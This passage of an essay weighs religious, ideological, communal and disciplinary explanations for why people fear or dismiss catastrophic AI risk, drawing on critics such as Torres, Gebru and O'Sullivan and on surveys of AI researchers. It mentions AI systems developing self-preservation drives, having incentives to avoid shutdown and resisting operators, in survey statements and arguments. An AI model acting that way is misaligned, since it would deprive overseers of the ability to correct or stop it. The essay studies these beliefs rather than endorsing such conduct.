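The view of AI as normal technology has only one mark of millenarianism, the terrestrial one, which almost any forecast about a technology would have. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave an early version of this view in 2017. According to CDAMM, he argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible and that AI belongs to the gradual development of civilization, as writing did. People who agree with him have no millenarian belief to explain, and neither do Margaret Mitchell and other present-harm critics. Millenarianism might therefore explain the views of some industry optimists, but it cannot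 explain those of skeptics in general.

How well AI doom fits Cohn's marks of millenarianism depends on how strictly one reads them, since Cohn was describing salvation and Yudkowsky expects none. CDAMM uses "millenarianism" in a looser sense that includes the destruction of humanity. Svenungsson, in *Millenarianism*, describes it as the expectation of radical betterment on earth, which would exclude Yudkowsky, but warns that any exact definition is partly a matter of choice. The looser sense is too broad, because it also covers people who feared nuclear war in 1962. They expected a sudden, imminent and total catastrophe on earth for everybody, and their fear was a response to real missiles.

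Cohn thought the movements he studied arose when traditional beliefs about a coming golden age took hold of the rootless poor in times of mass disorientation and anxiety. That description doesn't seem to fit the staff of an AI company. Cohn noted that some millenarians came from wealthy families, such as the Franciscan Spirituals of thirteenth-century Italy, many of whom gave up their riches. So wealth doesn't rule out millenarianism, but a critic who uses Cohn's criteria to call rich technologists millenarian needs a different explanation for their beliefs.

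### What an inheritance shows

Thomas Moynihan accepts much of the case that the fear of AI resembles religious belief and descends from it, but his Noema essay *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* denies that this discredits the fear. Moynihan is a historian of ideas and a visiting researcher at Cambridge University's Center for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has some stake in the answer. He finds religious forerunners for both sides. He compares accelerationists with the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval mystics whom Cohn also studied, who believed that a godly person was above moral restraint. He compares the worry about unaligned superintelligence with late medieval theologians' worry that an all-powerful God might act quite differently from how he had chosen to act so far.

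Moynihan then turns to an older argument about whether such a history discredits an idea. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was a secular form of Christian hope. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea, which people had come to only because the expected end of the world never came. He thought people then stretched the idea to answer the question of where history was going, and he blamed Christianity for teaching them to expect an answer.

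Moynihan thinks the fear of extinction may have gone through something similar. Extinction is a modern idea and a poor substitute for religious comfort, because it leaves nobody in the universe to value anything, whereas an apocalypse completes the universe's moral order. But Moynihan suspects that people have attached old expectations to the idea of extinction, especially the hope that a well-behaved superintelligence would settle every question for good. He thinks he made this kind of mistake himself at the end of his 2020 book on the history of that idea.

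His suspicion is more useful than a charge against all concern about AI risk because it identifies which beliefs to examine. The belief that history is about to reach a final, perfect state deserves more suspicion than the belief that a powerful machine could be dangerous. His general reason is that ideas with a long religious history may owe some of their appeal to that history, but he does not show that this is why they appealed to any particular AI researcher.

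Other scholars doubt that calling something a secular religion should count against it. Suzanne van Geuns, who studies religion at the University of Wisconsin, complains that Torres uses the phrase to expose a counterfeit. Her essay, *Beginning the intelligence age*, appeared in The Immanent Frame as part of a 2026 Social Science Research Council forum. She would use the phrase as "not a gotcha but a guidepost", to find where people are promising a better future, and her examples are Andreessen, Altman and Amodei. Amodei promises that AI will bring peace and prosperity more quickly, but anyone who explains his hopes by religion still has to explain his fears.

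J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, who introduce the forum in The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, say that talk of a "coming robot God" diverts attention from the growing power of companies. This is a claim about the belief's effect, and a belief can benefit a company that did not cause it. They end with a remark by another scholar, Monique Scheer, that new technologies have caused panics before and that most turned out to be "neither everything nor nothing". Her argument, like Thelot's list of failed prophecies, relies on the track record and requires no theory of anybody's religious needs.

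### Religious causes of skepticism

The symmetry requirement means looking for religious causes of skepticism too. The mathematician Alan Turing discussed one possibility, which he called the theological objection, in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. According to this objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so no machine can think. Turing did not accept this, but he answered it in theological terms. He replied that an almighty God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, and that people who built thinking machines would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more than parents do when they have children.

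Turing also suggested that the objection is popular because people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected this feeling to be strong among intellectuals because they value thinking so highly. He gave this causal explanation of skepticism about machine intelligence after he had answered the argument, which is the order Lewis recommended. The Discovery Institute's "human exceptionalism", which came up in the quarrel over AI denialism, may come partly from the same feeling.

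Someone could accept the theological objection and still fear AI, because a machine without a soul might be able to design a weapon. Trust in providence leads more directly to calm, because people who believe God has already decided how the world will end may see little point in guarding against some other ending. Some Americans take a similar view of climate change. In a 2016 survey cited by Torres (2017), 15% said that God controls the climate and 11% said that there was no need to worry about climate change because the apocalypse was coming. But religion can also make people more afraid of AI. Torres mentions fringe Christian groups that think AI may be the Antichrist.

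A religious cause of this kind might explain the views of some members of the public, but not obviously those of the best-known skeptics. Neither LeCun's argument nor Mitchell's depends on souls or providence. A critic could still claim that a hidden faith lies behind these arguments, but would need as much evidence as someone who claims that Yudkowsky's fear is a hidden faith.

### Does religion predict either belief?

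To pass the four tests, someone who says that religion causes either belief must first show that a religious background or need is present. After leaving the evangelical faith of their childhood, Torres took up transhumanism, a movement to overcome the limits of body and mind through technology, and has said that it filled "a religion-shaped hole". In 2001 the sociologist Stef Aupers spent four months in Silicon Valley and held about 40 interviews with people who worked on AI, virtual reality and similar technologies, as he recalls in The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past*. One programmer told him, "I will become a god!" Aupers concedes that the evidence for such techno-religion is "overly anecdotal".

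Even where religious or millenarian influence is present, it is not clear which belief about AI it predicts. Torres went from evangelical Christianity to enthusiasm for transhumanism, and then to fierce opposition to it. Some of the programmers Aupers met hoped for salvation through technology, while others had what they called a "Frankenstein fear" of it. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage AI that has experiences of its own, while more religious members of the public were more likely to support bans on it. These findings concern conscious AI, not catastrophe, but they are a reason not to assume that religion affects everyone's views in the same way. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites research in which thinking about God made people more willing to accept recommendations from AI systems.

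Comparisons between people of different faiths would be more informative. According to CDAMM, Geraci attributes Japan's friendliness towards robots to the Shinto belief that a sacred power is present in all things. This would be evidence that religious background shapes attitudes to AI, but Japan and the United States differ in much more than religion.

In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,409 American adults to compare Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Each person answered questions about the end of the world and then judged one of five kinds of global risk, assigned at random. One kind was technological, with unregulated AI as an example.

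Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, judged the risks in the survey to be more severe. People who thought God would cause it were less supportive of extreme preventive measures. These patterns held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. The survey cannot show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. Because respondents were divided among five kinds of risk, only about 280 would have judged the technological one.

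Nonreligious people thought the end of the world was less imminent than the religious groups did. If people without a religion generally needed a substitute apocalypse, one would expect the opposite, though a survey of ordinary Americans cannot rule out such a need among AI researchers. The study also offers some support for a religious explanation of optimism. People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more tolerant of risk, and Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and think their own actions matter, can put up with threats that distress others. This description resembles accelerationists, but the people who welcomed the end also gave more support to extreme action against the threats, which accelerationists oppose. The researchers found this result puzzling.

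A better test would be to ask AI researchers about their childhood religion and present beliefs, then compare concerned and skeptical researchers of the same age and specialty. Upbringing would matter more than present belief, because working with AI may weaken faith. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson et al., 2023) reached that conclusion partly from a survey that questioned people repeatedly between 2009 and 2020. If concerned researchers were less religious than their neighbours, their jobs might be the reason.

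Anyone who offers a religious explanation would still need to show that the religious cause works regardless of the evidence. Aupers explains the programmers' talk of ghosts and spirits with a theory from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who thought that magic comes from people feeling powerless before a world they can neither understand nor control. If so, the programmers' fear was at least partly a response to a fact, because complex software often is hard to understand and control. They would presumably be less afraid of a program they could predict.

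Outsiders can use dated predictions to see whether believers respond to evidence. In 1993 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that a greater-than-human intelligence would exist by 2030. If 2030 passes without one, believers who choose a later date without working out what they got wrong will look like the followers of a failed prophet.

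## Ideology as an explanation

Torres and Gebru describe the beliefs they criticize as both a bundle of ideologies and a secular religion. A critic who calls a belief ideological usually means that it is connected to power, and does not have to show that it resembles a faith or meets a religious need. But "ideological" has several meanings, and evidence that a belief is ideological in one sense is often not evidence that it is ideological in the others.

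### The senses of the word

In the neutral sense of a shared set of ideas and values, socialists and conservatives both have an ideology, and it is no insult to say so. In the critical sense, ideology is something to expose. The philosopher Raymond Geuss wrote in 1981 that critical theories aim at "making agents aware of hidden coercion", a passage reproduced in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013). Buchanan and Levinson, in *Theories of Ideology*, list the three kinds of criticism that Geuss distinguished:

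- Epistemic: the beliefs are false or misleading, or people formed them in a faulty way.
- Functional: the beliefs help to keep an unjust power in place, whether or not they are true.
- Genetic: the beliefs have a discreditable origin, such as a motive that the people who hold them don't know they have.

Suppose the people of a kingdom believe that God chose their king. An epistemic critic says God did not choose him. A functional critic says the belief keeps the people obedient, and a genetic critic says they believe it because the king pays the priests. These critics need different evidence, and any one of them could be right while the others are wrong.

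Only genetic criticism is by itself a causal explanation. Functional criticism becomes one only if the critic adds that people hold the belief because it helps the powerful. In *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, Roberts (2024) calls one version of functional criticism "worthless" for understanding how power works. That version defines ideology by the way it hides people's political agency from them.

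### TESCREAL and the descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven ideas and movements. Three of them are transhumanism, the rationalist community and effective altruism. The other four, in descriptions that mostly follow Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, are:

- Extropianism: people should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" minds.
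- Singularitarianism: humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.
- Cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism, with more emphasis on transforming the universe.
- Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres set out their theory in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they wanted to know which ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They studied the writings of leading figures in that race, investigative reports on the links between organisations, and histories of eugenics.

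They distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, and its supporters tried to improve the "human stock" by influencing who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within a generation. Transhumanism connects the two because twentieth-century eugenicists developed it. The word dates from 1957, according to Globaia, an organisation that has published notes on the paper. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised it, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society.

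This criticizes the effort to build AGI by pointing to its origins. Gebru and Torres discuss the fear of AGI mainly as a cover for that effort, since a company that talks about safeguarding humanity can escape blame for the unsafe products it already sells. Other critics have applied the theory to people who fear AGI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers claim all concern about alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, is rooted in eugenics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the theory to describe the roots of the AI safety movement.

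An idea's origin in eugenics is no better evidence against it than an origin in Christianity would be. Galton, who founded eugenics, also invented regression while studying heredity, and researchers now use it to show that hiring software discriminates against black applicants.

Gebru and Torres make a stronger argument that the old attitudes survive. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they think racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They cite the community's interest in IQ and some members' support for Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence. Such attitudes could affect beliefs about AI. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a single quantity that ranks everybody may easily believe that a machine with enough of it could do almost anything. But that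 includes curing every disease as well as killing everyone, so the attitude would encourage hope as much as fear.

Brennan doubts that Andreessen and the safety advocates share one faith, but grants that Andreessen and Yudkowsky share some assumptions, including that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise share the assumptions of liberal democracy, which a medieval peasant would need explained before American politics made any sense.

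Brennan's comparison shows how little the TESCREAL bundle can explain. A shared belief in liberal democracy helps to explain why Americans argue about elections, but not why a particular American votes Republican. Similarly, TESCREAL may explain why people in Silicon Valley spend so much time arguing about superintelligence, but it doesn't predict which side they will take.

People can also fear AI without holding the ideology. Brennan, who writes in a magazine with ties to effective altruism and is hardly neutral, says that effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Torres is a more striking example, because Torres gave up the ideology but kept much of the fear. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, and Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if advanced technologies keep developing at their current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost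 certainly a matter of when rather than if".

### Longtermism and its arithmetic

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, published a narrower critique in 2025. Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* leaves eugenics aside and criticizes the reasoning of longtermists and effective altruists. It accuses them of treating AGI as inevitable, giving guesses false precision, and presenting a contested moral theory as neutral. Because these criticisms are epistemic, they don't require an account of anyone's motives.

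The complaint about precision concerns calculations of this kind:

expected lives saved = reduction in the chance of extinction × lives at stake

If the future could contain a thousand trillion people, a project that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a billion lives on average, which makes almost any present need look small. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same project saves 8,000. Müller and Spielkamp object that nobody knows the probabilities. Observed frequencies give the probability of a coin flip, but surveys of AI researchers collect personal judgements about something that has never happened. Müller and Spielkamp also object that under a moral theory based on rights, large numbers do not outweigh a person's dignity.

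The objection is good when the chance of extinction is tiny. It matters much less to someone who thinks the chance is 10%, because reducing it to 9% would save, on average, 80 million people alive today. Brennan makes this point, arguing that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. Anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone within 30 years will want to prevent it, whatever they think about the far future. Longtermism can therefore explain why someone prioritizes a remote possibility, but not why someone thinks the danger is likely.

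Müller and Spielkamp's doubts about probabilities also apply to Prakash Narayanan's probability of "literally zero". Not everyone they accuse of determinism is a determinist. They cite Yudkowsky as a pessimistic one, but the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, and he and Soares want governments to make sure that nobody builds it.

### Inevitability and the free market

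The charge of determinism fits many industry optimists better. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, attacked what it called the mythology around AGI. Companies say that AGI is close, and that if one of them does not build it, another will. The institute argued that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already use, and investors a reason to keep paying for data centers. Its example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people are bad at cooperating to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it.

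This is mainly functional criticism. The institute adds an epistemic criticism, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey reflects opinion in early 2025, and a criticism that depends on the limits of current systems needs rechecking as those systems change.

The claim that AGI is inevitable has a weakness whatever the predicted date, because whether companies build AGI depends partly on what people decide, and people who believe they cannot stop it are less likely to try. Keane (2022) explains in *Ideology and Democracy* that for Marx an ideology was a set of dominant ideas that made an arrangement of power seem "natural". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, O'Sullivan makes the same complaint about executives who talk as if AI were "a natural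 force rather than a human choice".

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is the easiest target for critics of industry optimism. Besides its religious features, it is a free-market creed. Andreessen praises markets as the best way to organize a technological economy, and his "patron saints" include the economists Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises and Milton Friedman. He also says that a "demoralization campaign" against technology has run for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". These causes make very different claims about the world, but their supporters all want to restrain companies, which suggests that Andreessen groups them by their consequences for business rather than by the evidence for them.

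In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) place such views in a longer history. They start from the "Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1990s term for Silicon Valley's mixture of bohemian culture, technological determinism and a libertarian belief in property rights. They treat TESCREAL as its latest form. Their main evidence is that technology leaders admire Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent superintelligent machines run a society without money. Musk named his family office after one of the novels, and Amodei has praised the Culture's values in an essay on what AI could achieve.

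Amodei's presence on the list shows that this ideology extends to people who fear AI. Boucher and McAvan themselves say that science fiction does not strictly determine what technology leaders do. A belief in free markets is a more plausible explanation of optimism because it would make someone reluctant to accept a danger that seems to call for regulation. But to show that this belief caused Andreessen's calm, a critic would have to compare people who hold it with people who know as much about AI but do not hold it.

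### "Existential-risk talk serves the companies"

The present-harm critics' most common accusation is that talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI. Gebru and Torres, O'Sullivan, and Müller and Spielkamp all make it. O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power" and says the distraction it causes is "neither accidental nor benign".

The claim has some merit as an account of the effects of concern about AI risk. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is very powerful, and the AI Now Institute thinks such warnings encourage people to use AI. O'Sullivan argues that ordinary regulation looks trivial compared with preventing extinction. According to *Whose Safety?*, companies' safety frameworks do not include harms to black people among the conditions that require a company to act.

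The effects vary with what the speaker says about the danger, however, and different companies have different interests.

| Claim about the danger | How it could help companies | How it could hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| AI may soon be powerful enough to be dangerous | Attracts investors and customers | Invites rules for the largest models |
| A careful company must build it before a careless one does | Justifies speed | Commits the company to costly safety work |
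| Rival countries must not have it | Protects American AI developers from competition | Costs chipmakers foreign sales |
| Nobody should build superintelligence | Brings some publicity | Ends the most ambitious part of the business |

One of O'Sullivan's own examples belongs in the right-hand column. He complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, reserved its strongest obligations for large models and future systems. Those obligations required the largest developers to share technical information with the government and to show that their models were safe. These rules may neglect warehouse workers, but they don't favour the companies.

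Müller and Spielkamp argue that longtermists "conveniently" choose a danger that costs companies nothing. They reason that companies keep their profits if AI remains under control, and that profits won't matter otherwise because everyone will be dead. This overlooks the cost of prevention, since a pause or a licensing system would reduce profits long before anyone learned whether the danger was real.

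Even where talk of AI risk helps companies, it doesn't follow that anyone believes it for that reason. Makers of smoke alarms benefit from the fear of fire, but people feared fire before there were smoke alarms. A benefit to companies could affect what people say or believe in several ways. Executives might say things they don't believe, which would explain their words but not anyone's conviction. They might believe what suits them without noticing. Or a company might hire and promote people who already hold a useful belief, so that the belief spreads because it is useful, although each person came to it separately.

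O'Sullivan's best evidence of a motive is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees who had joined a company devoted to saving humanity threatened to leave unless he came back, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned and members of the board resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity". The episode shows that commercial interests defeated the board, but people can fear a danger and still act against that fear when their jobs are at stake. The employees might also have thought Altman was the best person to deal with the danger.

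O'Sullivan's own history also makes it unlikely that the belief came from company profits. He traces it from John von Neumann and Irving John Good, through the institute that Yudkowsky founded, to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published a year before OpenAI was founded. He says the trouble is how easily such ideas "become distorted once they enter political and commercial domains". That is a claim about how companies use the belief, not why people first held it.

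The claim is no better at predicting whether people will be afraid or calm, because the AI Now Institute thinks that AI's boosters and the people who warn of extinction both help to sell the idea of all-powerful machines. The causal claim needs evidence such as private messages in which executives mocked the fear they expressed in public, or a record of people becoming alarmed after their employers began to profit from alarm. Without such evidence, the accusation describes only a possible effect of the belief.

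### What the critics bring with them

Critics of ideology also have beliefs with a history. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who are the best-known proponents of the idea that AI is a normal technology, acknowledge this and present their idea as a worldview, which is close to the neutral sense of ideology. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* divides a worldview into basic assumptions, evidence and ways of interpreting it, ways of making predictions, and values. These parts support one another, so a faulty one can be hard to notice.

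The normal-technology view has all these parts. Its supporters assume that electricity and the internet are good guides to AI, look at how slowly organisations adopt new tools, predict gradual change, and prefer making society resilient to concentrating control of AI in a few hands. When a system does something astonishing in a test, they can reply that adoption will take decades. When years pass without a disaster, Yudkowsky can reply that the dangerous systems do not exist yet. Either reply may be correct, but both protect a worldview from evidence that might count against it.

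Present-harm critics often also distrust corporations. Müller and Spielkamp say openly that they focus on imbalances of power between companies, governments and the public. Someone who expects companies to exaggerate will treat a warning from an AI executive as advertising, and may then underestimate what the systems can do. But distrust could equally make a person more afraid, since a company that hides the harm its products do now would be hard to trust with a much more powerful system. Torres, for example, both distrusts the companies and fears extinction.

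The other commitment is to put present injustice first. This is relevant to whether the danger deserves priority, not to how likely it is, although someone tired of hearing about extinction might go from "this is a distraction" to "this will not happen". Müller and Spielkamp mostly avoid that step and say they take long-term risks seriously.

According to *Views on AI aren't binary*, some ethics researchers attribute worry about extinction to privilege, because extinction is the only harm from AI likely to reach elites. Privilege may influence what rich people worry about, but Andreessen is as well protected as anyone and does not worry about extinction. By the same reasoning, critics who see discrimination every day would give less thought to dangers they have not seen. Both explanations concern what people pay attention to, and neither gives a reason to think that the dangers they overlook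 are unreal.

### The reply from power

The philosopher Karen Ng (2025) draws on Geuss to argue that a critique of ideology is part of the society it criticizes and must apply to itself. By that standard, critics who ask who benefits from concern about AI risk must also ask who benefits from skepticism. When present-harm critics call extinction a distraction, they make it easier for Andreessen and his allies to resist rules on the most powerful models. Mitchell and Gebru plainly do not hold their views to help him. But if serving a company's interests were enough to discredit a belief, their views would be discredited along with Yudkowsky's.

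The critics can reply that the two sides are not equally powerful. Keane notes that, for Marx, only the dominant sets of ideas were ideologies. A billionaire who funds institutes and advises ministers shapes policy more than a scholar of algorithmic discrimination does, so it is fair to examine his ideas more closely. Müller and Spielkamp similarly complain that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources".

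This is a good reason to scrutinize the effects of powerful people's beliefs first. But it is not evidence about what caused those beliefs, and it does not reliably single out concern about AI risk. Now that Trump has called that concern a hoax, a critic who chooses which beliefs to examine by how powerful their holders are has to examine optimism about AI in Washington at least as closely as longtermism. The critic would also have to distinguish Amodei from a MIRI researcher who shares much of his fear but wants companies like his to stop.

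## Community membership and professional training

People who fear AI may share friends and colleagues as well as ideas. A community can influence what its members believe through its epistemic culture, meaning its habits about what counts as a good question, good evidence and a respectable claim. Historians learn from teachers and colleagues to look for a physician's letter when they wonder whether a king was ill, and doctors learn in the same way to look for a clinical trial when they wonder whether a drug works. AI safety has an epistemic culture, and so does machine learning, the field most research skeptics belong to.

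### The AI safety community

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept noticing a small, close-knit group at AI events whose members were interested in effective altruism and related ideas. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, began funding such causes on a large scale. Ahmed recalled in Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that she wanted to know what would happen to the group once it had that much money.

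In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities of the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce one another, and that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach well beyond the community.

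The paper opens with the example of an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build and joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She debates AI on the forums, decides to work on its risks, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. The people who persuaded her that AI is dangerous have also influenced her choice of career and her reading.

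Ahmed and colleagues say that the community's culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that anyone evaluating the claims has to understand the culture. This is partly right, because an outsider who hears a hundred safety researchers agree should ask how many of them reached their view separately. But a reader can check the method in a paper posted on a forum without knowing the author's social ties.

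People can also take part in the community without sharing its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took grants from Bankman-Fried's fund to free themselves from teaching and saw the money as just another grant. Other people told her that they did not agree with all of effective altruism's ideas but really liked the community.

The study shows that the proposed cause is present and that it favours concern. It does not show that the cause is more common among the concerned than among comparable people who disagree, because Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and leave out parallel ones. Researchers in AI ethics, for example, also have conferences, mentors and funders. The AI safety community may also be less uniform than outsiders expect, given the disagreement that *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found in interviews with 17 safety experts.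 The interviewer had asked them to give their own views without deferring to others, which may have brought out differences they would normally keep quiet.

Some members worry that the community spreads its conclusions faster than its arguments. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on a community forum, warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and accept the conclusions without understanding the reasons. Someone who did this would probably have accepted the opposite conclusion just as easily from a different group, so their belief would not depend on whether it was true. The post gives no figures for how often this happens.

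The fear predates the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. The community therefore explains, at most, how the fear spread and why it took its present form.

Skeptics may have helped make the community close-knit, since people whose colleagues laugh at them have good reason to look for other colleagues. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, where many academics regarded them as a fringe group. In the article's view, they escaped some of academia's baggage this way but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

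### The habits of machine learning

A typical machine learning paper proposes a method and reports how well it scores on a benchmark, a shared test that allows researchers to compare systems. Benchmark results settle many disputes that discussion alone would not. But a system that does not exist yet cannot be tested this way, so a researcher with this training may see an argument about superintelligence as the wrong kind of argument to take seriously.

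The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has described two ways of thinking about AI safety. In the engineering approach, researchers start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. In the philosophy approach, they start from very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. Someone trained in the engineering approach can dismiss a good argument because it came from the other approach, while someone used to the philosophy approach can accept a bad argument because nobody has asked for an experiment.

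*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* offers a little evidence about these tastes. In a pilot study, 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences read several introductions to AI safety and preferred the more technical, less philosophical ones. Those texts also tended to be by machine learning researchers, so the study cannot show whether readers were responding to the kind of evidence or to an author from their own field.

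Some researchers state the discipline's standards openly. In a survey by Severin Field, one participant complained that a text about AI risk contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said of predictions that extend a line on a graph, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." The second remark makes a rule about method a test of who counts as a scientist, and the rule is too strict, because demographers routinely extrapolate trends. But the same participant also gave a reason that anyone can examine, which was that AI progress might plateau.

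The disciplinary habits that may make it hard to publish speculation about superintelligence may also make it hard to publish work by critics of AI's present harms. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. Metcalf told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had objected to some of the issue's papers because the papers explicitly discussed power or seemed too negative about the community. This evidence comes from people whose papers had trouble finding a publisher, and reviewers can dislike criticism of their colleagues even when industrialists have no influence on them.

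These habits predict a refusal to guess about AI risk, or a lack of interest in the question, better than they predict LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero. A researcher who refuses to believe anything about future AI without an experiment should reject confident reassurance as firmly as confident alarm. Hinton and Bengio spent their careers in the same discipline and became alarmed, so the training does not determine anyone's opinion.

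If a skeptic is calm about AI risk because he wants experimental evidence first, an experiment in which an AI system resists its operators ought to worry him. If he finds a new objection to every such experiment, he is calm for some other reason. Still, demanding experiments is a problem when the feared event can happen only once, because the decisive experiment would be the catastrophe itself.

### Gates's interviews

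Safety researchers may agree that AI is dangerous because people who already think so are more likely to join the field, which is selection, or because working in the field persuades them, which is socialization. The same two explanations apply to machine learning researchers who dismiss the danger. Both may be true of either group, and observing a group at one point in time cannot show how much each contributes.

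Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, collected some of the earliest useful evidence by interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates asked them to assess two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

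In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that researchers who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. The effect was weak, and either process could have produced it. Thirty of the 97 researchers had never heard of AI alignment but thought the first argument was valid. They evidently did not need the community to find it convincing, although thinking that a system will misunderstand its designers is a much weaker belief than expecting a catastrophe.

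Academics and industry researchers were about equally sympathetic. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic than others, which is some evidence against the view that success in machine learning makes people less worried about AI risk. Gates did not correct for the large number of comparisons in the analysis, so some of these results may be due to chance.

Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. This is the closest thing to evidence of change over time, but it is weak because the researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who had interviewed them. The lasting effect might also have been greater skepticism, and there was no comparison group that spent the hour discussing something else.

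The sample was not typical either. Gates explained in a forum comment that the invitation did not mention AI safety, which should have kept it from attracting mainly people worried about AI. But few people replied, and Gates thought those who did were unusually friendly. Friendly people may be more willing to tell an interviewer that an argument is good.

### Field's survey

Field used 42 of Gates's transcripts to write the questions for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He invited 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated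 the statements again.

Field found two clusters of belief. The "controllable tool" cluster includes the beliefs that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The "uncontrollable agent" cluster includes the beliefs that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field grouped statements that participants tended to agree with together, which does not divide the participants into two camps. Among them, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

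The table gives the average answer of each professional group before the reading.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Advanced AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
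| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups have similar views on self-preservation, which sounds like the most speculative item. They differ much more on whether an off switch would work, a question that engineers and philosophers could discuss together.

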